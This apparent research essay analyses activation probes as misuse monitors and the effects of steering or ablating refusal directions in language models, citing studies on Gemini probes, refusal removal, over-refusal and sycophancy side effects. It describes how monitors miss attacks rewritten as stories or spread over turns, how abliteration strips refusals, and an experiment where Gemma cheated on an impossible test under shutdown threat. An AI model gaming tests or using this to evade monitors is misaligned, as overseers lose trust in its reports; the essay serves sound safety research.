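Now suppose a wrongness score flags 90 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful requests that the model answers and about 99 of the 9,850 harmless ones, so a reviewer would read about 117 requests to find the 18.

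Using both scores divides the traffic into four groups:

| Refusal forecast | Wrongness score | Harmful | Harmless | Likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | High | 72 | 0.5 | None, since the model will decline |
| Refuse | Low | 8 | 49.5 | Check for needless refusals |
| Answer | High | 18 | 98.5 | Review first |
| Answer | Low | 2 | 9,751.5 | None |

The wrongness score alone would produce 189 alarms without showing which of those requests the model was about to refuse. Adding the refusal forecast cuts the number of alarms to review by more than a third without losing any of the 18. Using both also helps a developer measure over-refusal, because 86 per cent of the requests in the second row are harmless. The forecast alone would mix those requests with the 80 justified refusals.

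Forecasting whether the model will refuse is useful when the operator must act before seeing the reply, for instance because the model is an agent that might delete files as its first step. If the operator can wait, they can read the reply to see whether the model refused.

Because refusals are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct predictions. At the rates in Gao's test, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a forecaster would find about 93 of the 130 refusals and wrongly predict refusal for 494 of the 9,870 requests the model would answer. A service that cut off every predicted refusal to save computation would mostly cut off useful replies.

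### If the score fails on answered requests

The 18 detections depend on the wrongness score being equally sensitive to refused and answered requests. There is a good reason to doubt this, since a model may answer a harmful request precisely because it didn't recognise the harm. If the score flags all 80 refused harmful requests but only 10 of the 20 answered ones, its overall sensitivity is still 90 per cent. At an overall sensitivity of 80 per cent, it could miss every answered harmful request. With these numbers, the guaranteed minimum is

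answered harmful requests flagged ≥ 100 × sensitivity − 80

A developer therefore needs to measure sensitivity on answered harmful requests separately. An average over all harmful requests will mostly reflect the easy ones.

False alarms can cluster in the same way. The score produces 99 false alarms on the harmless requests. If 40 of those fall on the 50 needless refusals, only 10 of the refusals will appear in the second row of the table, and the developer would conclude that the model is much less overcautious than it is.

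### The same traffic under the other readings

Suppose the score measures badness of any kind, and 400 of the answered harmless requests ask for something rude, reckless or ugly. If the monitor flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the other answered harmless requests, false alarms among answered requests rise from about 98 to about 455, while the reviewer still finds only 18 harmful requests.

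If the score measures what the current role favours, the monitor can fail just as the model becomes more dangerous. When a user talks the model into playing a character like Gilg and colleagues' evil persona, the model may both favour harmful tasks and stop refusing them. Combining the preference score with the refusal forecast then doesn't help much, because the same change makes both fail, and the harmful requests end up in the last row of the table, among thousands of ordinary ones.

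Under the wording reading, the monitor catches bluntly worded requests and misses disguised ones. People who expect a monitor have a reason to disguise what they want.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed activation probes in the version of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes detect a type of misuse rather than wrongness in general, but their errors show which cases are difficult for a monitor. The researchers compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests:

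| Type of request | Error | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
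| Attacks rewritten as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The last row comes close to testing the probe on harmful requests that the model answered. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each attack into a story, then used an automated judge to check that the model's reply was harmful. The probe caught about 91 per cent of plain attacks but only about 58 per cent of these. At that rate, a monitor would catch 11 or 12 of the 20 answered harmful requests in the 10,000-request example, instead of 18. Real answered requests may well be easier to detect, since few users work this hard to hide their purpose.

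Wording explains some of the probe's errors. The probe raised about ten times as many false alarms on harmless security questions as on ordinary requests, and it missed five times as many attacks when they were rewritten as stories. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed more than twice as many rewritten attacks as plain ones, so some of them must be hard to recognise even for a model that reads the whole text.

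A monitor also has to combine scores from many tokens. The simplest probe in the study, a linear one that averaged over the whole prompt, missed 99 per cent of attacks inside very long prompts. These prompts run to about 900,000 tokens, so a 20-token request makes up one part in 45,000 of the average. The chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, so that harmless text can't dilute a short harmful passage. Even an accurate wrongness direction could fail in long documents unless its users combined scores in a similar way.

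### Why use probes at all?

A probe takes very little compute to run because it uses activations the model has already computed. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, a linear probe over all the layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, linear probes performed about as well as fine-tuned classifiers when both had thresholds that would block 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of user conversations. That rate would produce about 10 false alarms in the 10,000-request example, compared with 99 at 1 per cent.

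Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so they contain no information about future behaviour beyond what is in that input. An ideal observer could do as well from the text alone, but in practice useful information may be much easier to extract from activations.

A probe that takes little compute can also screen requests for a language model that takes more. It clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones to the language model. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. But if the probe gives a harmful request a very low score, the request never reaches the language model.

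*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also recommends probes as a first stage. Its probes detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user, with a mean AUROC above 0.91 on realistic data from outside their training set. A question about chest pain is high-stakes even though nobody has done anything wrong, so a wrongness direction would be a poor substitute for such a probe.

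### High AUROC, useless alarm

A score can rank requests well overall and still miss every unsafe one when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a test contains 100 safe cases, of which 8 score above every unsafe case and 92 score below every unsafe case. A random unsafe case then outscores a random safe one 92 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But because those 8 safe cases score highest, an operator who can tolerate only 5 false alarms has to set the threshold above all the unsafe cases, and the monitor detects none of them.

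Gao found a similar result in AgentDojo, a test in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold chosen for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Thresholds calibrated to allow 10 per cent false alarms produced 19 to 20 per cent on the test cases.

Repeated checks add more false alarms. If a monitor checks a safe conversation n times, each time with a false-alarm rate of p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

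1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per check has a 40 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm over ten checks. At the 1 per cent rate from the 10,000-request example, the chance is 18 per cent over 20 checks. Errors within one conversation often aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher. The operator should measure false alarms per conversation or task, since that is how users and reviewers encounter them.

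A low false-alarm rate also takes many safe examples to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that a threshold keeps false alarms at or below a rate α, the operator needs at least m independent safe cases, where

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 cases for a 5 per cent rate, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. A test on a few dozen harmless prompts can't show that a direction rarely raises false alarms, even if the separation looks clean.

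### Predicting cheating without preventing it

A monitor can work even if the signal it reads doesn't cause the behaviour it predicts. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, an informal experiment from 2026, shows how much a signal's power to predict behaviour can differ from its power to control it. An independent researcher told Gemma-2-2B that it was a coding assistant on its eighth and last attempt at an impossible test, and threatened it with shutdown if it failed. The model could cheat by setting a variable that falsely marked the solution as verified. It had no special training in cheating, but it cheated in 26 per cent of the unsteered replies in the main experiment.

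The researcher trained a probe to distinguish cheating from honest replies, then removed its direction from every token at layer 20 while the model wrote new ones. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each reply cheated:

| Scenario | Cheating before and after removal, judged by Sonnet | Cheating before and after removal, judged by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| False verification, no steering | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
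| False verification, steered toward calm and confidence | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Copying a stored answer, with the same steering | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

The average change was zero when Sonnet judged the replies and a fall of 9 percentage points when Opus did, with nearly all of that fall coming from one scenario. Each figure is based on only 30 to 50 replies. The judges also disagreed badly about the unsteered replies before removal (first row). There was no sign of a large, consistent effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

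The researcher built another direction from stories about agents acting with or without permission. Steering against this one did lower cheating, by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine conditions, according to Sonnet, the only judge used. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one intervention removed a direction at layer 20 and the other added a different direction at layer 17. Gilg and colleagues also found that adding Gemma's preference vector changed the model's choices while removing it hardly did, so the type of intervention may matter as much as the direction.

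The researcher also trained a different set of probes to predict cheating before the model began its reply. Their AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 within familiar conditions, but it fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as guessing, when a whole condition was left out of the training data. The conditions had different cheating rates, so the probes could do well by recognising the condition. This result is more damaging for monitoring because a good monitor has to work in new conditions, even if its direction has no effect on behaviour.

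Other experiments have also found that a direction can predict a behavior without controlling it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used probes to detect three patterns in models' written reasoning. Steering along one probe's direction didn't change the pattern at any strength tested, and it did no better than steering along random directions. However, one pattern had too few examples for a firm conclusion. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a model may hold readable information that doesn't influence its output.

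A direction that predicts a behaviour can sometimes also be used to control it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) studies models that exploit flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Difference-of-means directions detected this behaviour, and steering along them reduced it. The researchers used the same direction for both, steering only when its score passed a threshold.

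The causal direction may also correspond to something that precedes the cheating. *Breaking Bad* (2026) builds a direction for tasks that are going badly, without using any examples of cheating, and finds that steering along it affects reward hacking. A monitor based on this direction could warn earlier than one trained on cheating, but it would also flag honest struggles with a difficult task.

Causation matters for monitoring when the model changes or somebody tries to evade detection. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features and found that a probe used some features the model relied on for its answer and some the model did not. Removing the shared features changed the model's answers far more often than removing the same number of the others, which changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. Further training, or a prompt written to fool the monitor,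 might therefore lower the score without changing the harmful behaviour. A score built from the shared features would probably be harder to evade this way, because changing those features would tend to change the behaviour too.

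## Does steering refusal change what the model judges to be wrong?

A chatbot steered to refuse nearly every request for help with fraud behaves more safely, but it may judge fraud just as it did before. A model that has stopped refusing may still answer, when asked, that fraud is wrong. A change in how often a model refuses therefore doesn't show that its values have improved or worsened, unless refusing and judging depend on the same thing inside the model.

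Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found several distinct refusal directions with a large shared component. Steering along them produced similar refusal rates but different wording. Some directions made the model give moral judgments or professional disclaimers, while others made it mention safety, the law or harm. If the choice of direction can determine whether a refusal sounds moral, moral wording is weak evidence that the model judged the request to be wrong.

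A small calculation shows how an edit aimed at refusal could affect moral judgment. In the two-number model, where an activation is (w, r), let the refusal direction be v = (a, b), with length 1. When somebody asks whether a certain fraud was wrong, the activation is (1, 0), because the content is wrong but no refusal is coming. The score along v is then a, and ablation leaves a wrongness value of

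w′ = 1 − a²

The model loses 1 per cent of its wrongness signal if a is 0.1, 36 per cent if a is 0.6, and half with the even mixture (1, 1)/√2. The loss depends on how much wrongness the refusal direction contains, which researchers have to measure in each model.

### Moral content from pretraining, refusal from later training

Reblitz-Richardson studied this overlap in four chat models, most thoroughly in OLMo-3-7B. Ai2, which developed OLMo-3, has released copies of the model from many stages of training, so researchers can see when a representation appears.

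Reblitz-Richardson derived three moral directions from everyday stories, fables and the ETHICS benchmark. These directions span a moral subspace, the set of all vectors made by adding multiples of them. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the directions already had a cosine of 0.869 with their final pretrained form, and this rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. The first round of chat training rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with the pretrained version. Later rounds, including reinforcement learning, hardly moved it. A probe could separate moral from neutral content perfectly at every stage, so the rotation didn't erase that distinction.

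The pretrained representation may also have some internal structure. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked at dilemmas in which two moral concerns conflict. At every layer of OLMo-2 1B, a dilemma's direction overlapped more with the directions for its own two concerns than with those for unrelated concerns. The overlap was small, though, at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

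Refusal in OLMo-3, by contrast, seems to be mostly a product of training after pretraining, with a faint precursor in the pretrained model. Reblitz-Richardson took the difference between the pretrained model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, at the token where the chat model's refusal is later determined. The resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, though comparable random directions rarely exceed 0.070. The cosine didn't grow during the last part of pretraining.

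The paper contrasts 0.155 for the refusal direction with 0.999 for the moral subspace, which exaggerates the difference because the 0.999 was measured between two points within pretraining and the 0.155 between the pretrained and finished models. Between those same two models, the figure for the moral subspace is 0.757, which is still much higher than 0.155. But the refusal direction comes from a chat-template token that has no special role before chat training, so some of its change may reflect the token rather than refusal.

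### Copying one request's content into another

A mechanism that forms late in training could still use information the model learned early. To test whether refusal does, Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching, which means running a model on one text while replacing part of its activation with the corresponding part from another text. The texts were pairs of similar requests, such as one for a plan to embezzle from an employer and one for a plan to handle the employer's money honestly. If copying in part of the honest request's activation lowers the embezzlement request's refusal score, refusal depends on something that differs between the two requests.

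To narrow down what that is, the researcher can copy only the part of the difference that lies along k moral directions:

h′ = h + P(h_twin − h)

Here h is the activation for one request, h_twin is the activation for its counterpart, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies within the k directions. The transfer coefficient compares this partial copy with a full one:

R(k) = change in the score from the partial copy / change in the score from the full copy

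A coefficient near 1 would mean that the moral directions account for nearly everything that affects the score, and one near 0 that they account for almost nothing. In a rank sweep, Reblitz-Richardson increased k from 1 to 16 and computed the coefficient in OLMo-3 for the refusal score and for a judgment score, which comes from the direction that separates moments before an approving verdict from moments before a disapproving one.

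| Moral directions copied | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on judgment keeps growing as more moral directions are added, but the effect on refusal stops growing after three. Copying along a single harm direction gave a coefficient of 0.33 for refusal, and copying along sixteen moral directions did no better. Random directions transferred almost nothing. About three quarters of what affects refusal in these pairs lies outside the moral directions, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on harm and hardly at all on wider moral content.

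The gap between judgment and refusal is less certain than the table suggests. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs of requests, and the 95 per cent interval for a closely related measure of the gap runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to establish whether the gap exists. The flat refusal curve is better evidence for the gap. It appeared in the original 23 pairs and again, less clearly, in 19 new ones. The interval around the curve's last value, 0.13 to 0.41, is well below 0.66, but 0.66 is also an estimate, and the paper gives no interval for it.

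Both scores are also internal measurements. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17 per cent of the requests with the worst intentions, so there was little refusal behaviour to check the scores against.

The single direction in the first row of the table captured 97 per cent of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, yet copying along it barely changed either score. This matters to anyone who builds a moral direction by averaging, because a direction can summarise moral content very well and have almost no influence on what the model judges or refuses.

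### Moral judgment after ablation

Reblitz-Richardson also ablated the refusal direction in three models and had them answer 48 multiple-choice moral questions before and after:

| Model | Refusal rate on harmful requests | Accuracy on moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 → 0 | 0.75 → 0.73 or 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 → 0 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

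The paper gives OLMo-3's accuracy after ablation as 0.73 in its main text and 0.79 in an appendix. Each question is worth about 0.02, so the model got either one fewer answer right than before ablation or two more, and neither result suggests a real change. This fits the calculation above. Only about 0.10 of the length of OLMo-3's refusal direction lies in the moral subspace, so a would be at most 0.1 and the loss at most 1 per cent.

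After the ablation, Llama gave seven fewer correct answers. Ablating random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.747, so the drop wasn't merely the result of disturbing the model. At half strength, the ablation didn't lower Llama's refusal rate, but Llama still gave four fewer correct answers. A developer who monitored only the refusal rate would have missed this drop in accuracy.

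A fall in accuracy doesn't show which way the judgments moved. Llama might have approved more wrong acts, condemned more acceptable ones, or made more errors of both kinds, and each result would have different implications for a claim about its values. A better test would count the two kinds of error separately.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) independently tested how suppressing refusal affects moral judgment, using three models, several steering methods and a set of short moral dilemmas. Accuracy fell sharply in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly at all in Qwen-2.5-7B, the same pattern as in the table. Across the models and methods, suppressing refusal changed moral judgment by up to 26 per cent.

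Siu and colleagues didn't test steering toward more refusals, because adding the refusal vector tends to make a model refuse everything. For a developer who wants more refusals, the most relevant evidence is still the reply inversion task. Steering toward refusal in that task seemed to leave judgments of harm mostly unchanged, but it may only have made the word "No" more likely.

### An insensitive test

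Another experiment on OLMo-3 shows why unchanged accuracy can be weak evidence. Reblitz-Richardson used a different form of ablation on the refusal direction. Of 100 harmful requests, the model then refused 33 it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Its accuracy on 120 moral questions went from 0.742 to 0.750.

Ablating the refusal direction changed many refusals but had little effect on judgment. This is weak evidence that the two are separate, because ablating the judgment direction also left accuracy about the same, at 0.758, although it made the model refuse 12 more requests. This form of ablation may be unable to impair judgment at all. The 48-question test is more convincing because it did detect a loss in Llama.

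The companion note *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six ways that measurements like these can fail and still return a plausible number. One is measuring a layer after the model's decision is already fixed. Reblitz-Richardson adds that other research programmes have yet to replicate the work. Siu and colleagues' results support the contrast between Llama and Qwen, but not the account of what refusal depends on in OLMo-3.

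### Why Llama differs from OLMo

Whether removing refusal changes a model's moral judgments probably depends on what the model bases its refusals on. If it refuses because of a narrow harm signal, an edit can remove that signal's influence and leave the rest of the model's moral representation alone. The edit is likely to affect judgment too if refusal relies on the same broad moral content that the model uses for judging.

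Llama seems to be of the second kind. In interchange patching at layer 12, the moral directions transferred 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction transferred only 0.59 of the effect on refusal. In OLMo-3 at the same layer, the moral directions transferred 0.43 of the effect on refusal and 0.53 of the effect on judgment, a small gap. The two models differ more clearly in refusal, which depends on the moral directions about twice as much in Llama as in OLMo-3.

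"Broad moral content" may be too specific a name for what Llama uses. Reblitz-Richardson found that four harm directions accounted for 21 per cent of the influential part of Llama's moral subspace, while four directions built from positive and negative sentiment accounted for 24 per cent. Harm clearly doesn't explain all of it, but some of the remainder could be a general sense of good and bad, which would fit the general-evaluation reading.

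The decision to refuse also forms at different depths in the two models. Llama's refusal score fell when Reblitz-Richardson copied harmless content into a harmful request between layers 8 and 14, but not reliably at layer 16, where OLMo-3's score still fell. According to Reblitz-Richardson, Llama's decision forms early from broad moral content, so its refusal direction carries some of that content.

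Comparing the refusal and judgment directions at the last token before the answer would not have revealed any of this. Their cosine there was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama. An auditor relying on these numbers would have picked Llama as the model whose refusals were safest to edit, but steering damaged its judgment the most. By that token Llama's answer is already determined, and activations vary along only about 8 to 15 independent dimensions.

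Qwen's refusals depend on more than the harm direction, but with 19 pairs of requests, Reblitz-Richardson couldn't tell whether the refusals depend on moral content as broadly as Qwen's judgments do.

GPT-OSS-20B doesn't fit the comparison because removing a single direction either left most of its refusals in place or made its replies incoherent. Its decisions also changed with its written reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that a harmless request would help cause harm, the model refused in all seven cases. In a model like this, a refusal may depend on an argument the model writes while reasoning, so steering one direction could miss much of what determines the refusal.

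These models differ in size, training data, design and whether they reason before answering, so the study can't show which difference makes refusal depend on moral content. A developer who wants to know whether editing refusals will affect a particular model's judgment has to test that model.

### Fewer refusals, much the same opinions

Removing refusals can also leave a model's political opinions largely unchanged. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared two open models with "uncensored" versions from which other people had removed the refusal direction. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, had each model judge statements about Taiwan's status and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Scores ran from −1 for the position of the People's Republic of China to +1 for that of the Republic of China (Taiwan).

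In NVIDIA's Bolt model, removing refusals changed the scores by at most 0.06. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same intervention ended every refusal about 1989 and raised the scores by 0.21 to 0.34. Qwen's position shifted somewhat, so its refusals and opinions weren't completely separate, but the position didn't reverse. The model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC.

The uncensored Bolt also became more willing to answer "yes" to statements on both sides. If every question in a test of moral judgment asked whether an act was acceptable, a model that had only become more likely to say yes would seem to approve of more wrongs. Half the questions should therefore ask whether the act is wrong, so that a general tendency to say yes cancels out.

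### Side effects on other decisions

In Siu and colleagues' tests, suppressing refusal hardly changed Qwen-2.5-7B's moral accuracy, but it tended to make models more sycophantic (readier to agree with the user) and more likely to prolong conversations. The models' scores on reasoning tests were stable, so a standard check of their abilities could easily miss these effects.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects of removing refusals in a task unrelated to refusal. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and a version of each edited to remove refusals received identical briefings on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Each model had to bet on whether a share would rise or fall, state its confidence and write one sentence criticizing its decision. The models made 21,600 decisions over 18 weeks, counting five attempts at each. The original models never refused in this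 task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

| Measure | Gemma, change after edit | Qwen, change after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that a share would rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła preregistered this prediction, and the increase appeared in both rising and falling weeks. The edited models didn't become better investors. Confidence rose in some of them and fell in others, which counts against the idea that removing refusals simply makes models bolder. They used fewer words of doubt and more phrases such as "although", but they were about as consistent as before when given the same decision again.

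The other findings are more tentative. Fafuła had also predicted that the edit would remove very low confidence ratings, but such ratings were too rare in any version to test this. Fafuła was supposed to finalize the list of doubt words before the experiment but did so afterwards. Fafuła also discarded and repeated an early Gemma run because the edited model came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions.

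It is also uncertain whether the refusal direction itself was responsible. The same person edited both models, by a procedure that isn't fully public, and Fafuła didn't compare them with models given a random edit of equal size. The loss of judgment in Llama is convincing because Reblitz-Richardson made a similar comparison, with random directions. Fafuła's experiment also covers only one task, in Polish.

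If the refusal direction is responsible, one possible reason, on the general-evaluation reading, is that it partly represents badness in general. Removing it might then make both requests and a share's prospects look better. Fafuła mentions that the models may have become more positive in general, but the experiment can't distinguish this from optimism only about shares. Asking the edited models to rate essays, meals and holiday plans would be a simple test.

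Fafuła didn't test moral judgment, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't test financial decisions. Still, if an edited model answers moral questions as it did before, a developer shouldn't assume that only its refusals have changed.

### Training harm and refusal to move together

If a model recognises harm and still complies, a developer might want to strengthen the link between the two signals instead of steering refusal alone. Chua and colleagues developed a training method for this called HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. For harmful requests, part of the training minimises

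L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the instruction, and p_ref is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the template token. The target m is 0.5, and each term falls to zero once its similarity reaches that target. For harmless requests, training pushes both similarities to zero or below.

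Similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Chua and colleagues added these because models often register harm while writing a harmful reply, even when they did not register it in the request. Other parts of the training teach the model to refuse harmful requests in words and to answer harmless ones much as the original model would.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
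| Harmfulness of replies to four jailbreaks, from 0 to 1 | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.63 → 0.13 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 10.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 2.6% |
| Average score on general ability tests | 0.668 → 0.670 | 0.714 → 0.717 |

Ordinary refusal training on the same data also made the replies much less harmful, with scores of 0.16 and 0.26, but the models then refused 24 and 34 per cent of the safe prompts. HARC made them better at distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones. The results were more mixed in larger models. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the harmfulness score fell from 0.52 to 0.15, but needless refusals on another test, CoCoNot, rose from 2.7 to 14.8 per cent.

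Despite the method's name, its formula doesn't make refusal depend on harmfulness, because it contains two separate penalties that a model could satisfy independently. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the layers that Chua and colleagues targeted. This alignment would appear whenever both signals rise for the same requests, just as the ordinary sample in the two-number model gave a single mixed direction. To show that the harmfulness signal now drives refusal, a researcher would have to change that signal alone and check whether refusals follow it more closely than before training.

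HARC changes more than refusal. Requests rewritten by the PAIR jailbreak had low harmfulness scores before training and scores like those of plain harmful requests afterwards. The model may have learned to recognise disguised harm, or its harmfulness score may now partly reflect refusal. Chua and colleagues didn't test moral judgment after training, so we don't know whether HARC changes what the model judges to be wrong. The reply inversion task would be a useful test, because a model that had learned to recognise disguised harm should answer that the rewritten request could cause harm.

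Several results suggest that HARC strengthens an existing link and doesn't give refusal a deeper basis. Chua and colleagues say it amplifies a recognition signal the model already has rather than creating one. CodeAttack produces almost no harmfulness signal, and training lowered its scores only from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Qwen, which left it the most effective of the four jailbreaks. The protection is also fragile. In Llama, further training on about 160 harmful examples undid it, about as quickly as it undid ordinary refusal training. A rival method that changes activations more broadly lasted until about 400 examples.

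Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring such methods by how deep they make refusal, and defines refusal as deeper when it depends on more of the moral content that the model uses for judging. If a method deepened refusal, the refusal curve in the rank sweep would keep rising along with the judgment curve. HARC ties refusal to harm, but OLMo-3's refusals already depended on harm, so there is little reason to expect HARC to make the curve rise. Llama's refusals seem to depend on broader moral content, so training on harm alone might even narrow what they depend on. Running the sweep on both models before and after HARC would show whether the curve rises in OLMo-3 and whether refusal narrows in Llama.

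A deeper link between refusal and moral judgment might also have drawbacks. Of the three models, Llama's refusals were the hardest to remove by ablation. It still refused nearly half of harmful requests, but removing its other refusals impaired its moral judgment. If this pattern is typical, refusals with a broad moral basis would be more durable, but any edit that did weaken them would be more likely to change what the model judges to be wrong, even if the edit was meant only to reduce needless refusals.

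## What does steering along a wrongness representation change?

A developer who wants to change a model's moral judgments, and not only its refusals, might steer along a wrongness direction. If the direction represents how wrong a case is, adding it to the activation makes the model treat harmless cases as harmful, while subtracting it makes the model treat harmful cases as harmless. Neither changes the weight the model gives to avoiding wrongdoing, although a developer might expect adding the direction to increase it.

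### An altered gauge and an altered goal

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and somebody wants a cooler house. They can lower the target to 17 or tamper with the thermometer so that it reads 3 degrees too high. The house settles at 17 degrees either way, but with the tampered thermometer, the display shows 20, and a frost alarm that uses the same thermometer and is set for 5 degrees won't sound until the house reaches 2. The heating behaves the same in both cases, so to tell which change they made, we have to check something else that depends on the temperature reading.

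Steering along a wrongness direction resembles tampering with the thermometer. It changes the score but not the model's weights, so later layers still respond to any given score as they did before. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses when

c·s > t

where s is the wrongness score, c is how much wrongness counts, and t is the model's inclination to help. Steering changes s, and greater concern about wrongness would change c. If c is 1 and t is 0.6, the two changes have different effects:

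| Request | Value of c·s at first | After adding 0.7 to s | After doubling c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a birthday party | 0, answers | 0.7, refuses | 0, answers |
| Invent an excuse for missing work | 0.4, answers | 1.1, refuses | 0.8, refuses |
| Forge a prescription | 1, refuses | 1.7, refuses | 2, refuses |

Only steering makes the model refuse to plan the party. Greater concern has no effect there, because the model doesn't represent the request as wrong. An experiment that used only the other two requests couldn't distinguish steering from greater concern.

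Another test is to ask the model for its assessment directly. In the reply inversion task, steering along the harmfulness direction changed whether the model said a request could cause harm, which supports the argument. But a direction found in practice may also contain something that later layers use to make the model more cautious, in which case steering would change more than the assessment. The argument also doesn't establish whether judging an act to be wrong gives the model any motive to avoid it.

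*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which steering Qwen3 toward disgust made it condemn acts more harshly overall. The model still condemned acts more when it rated them as more harmful. We can write this as

condemnation = a + b × harm

If steering only shifted the model's ratings, it would raise the intercept, a, adding the same amount of condemnation to every act, while greater concern about harm would raise the slope, b. The overall increase in condemnation looks like a change in a. The slope may also have changed, because the only reported evidence about it is that the correlation stayed positive, and a correlation doesn't measure steepness.

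Making a model treat a case as a moral matter can also make its verdict harsher. Liga and colleagues built a direction for the moral category in a study of 14 models. Adding it to prompts ending in "is a matter of" raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points. When the prompt asked for a verdict but didn't include the word "morally", adding the same direction made verdicts less favourable for moral phrases, phrases about other norms, and descriptive phrases. One step of steering lowered them by 5 to 51 per cent of the gap between verdicts on the better and worse versions in a pair.

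*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) aims at something closer to an altered goal, namely how much the context of an act counts. Its measure compares the probability of choosing a rule-breaking action with and without some added context:

change = P(break the rule | added context) − P(break the rule | original case)

If steering made rule-breaking look worse by the same amount in both versions, the effect would mostly cancel out, so the measure is better suited to detecting a change in how the model weighs context.

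### Why steering spoils the monitor

If v has length 1, adding αv changes every score at that layer from s to s + α. Suppose a monitor flags requests that score above 0.5, and that harmful requests score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1. A developer who subtracts 0.5 from every score to reduce needless refusals also lowers the harmful requests to 0.4, so the monitor misses them. Adding 0.5 raises the harmless requests to 0.6, so the monitor flags everything.

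The developer can correct a reading taken immediately after the push by subtracting α. This doesn't work after ablation, which makes every score zero. Subtracting α may also fail at later layers, because they transform the altered activation and the push no longer adds the same amount to every score. Reading the score before the push is safer. Asking the steered model whether a request is wrong isn't an independent check, because its answer may depend on the altered score.

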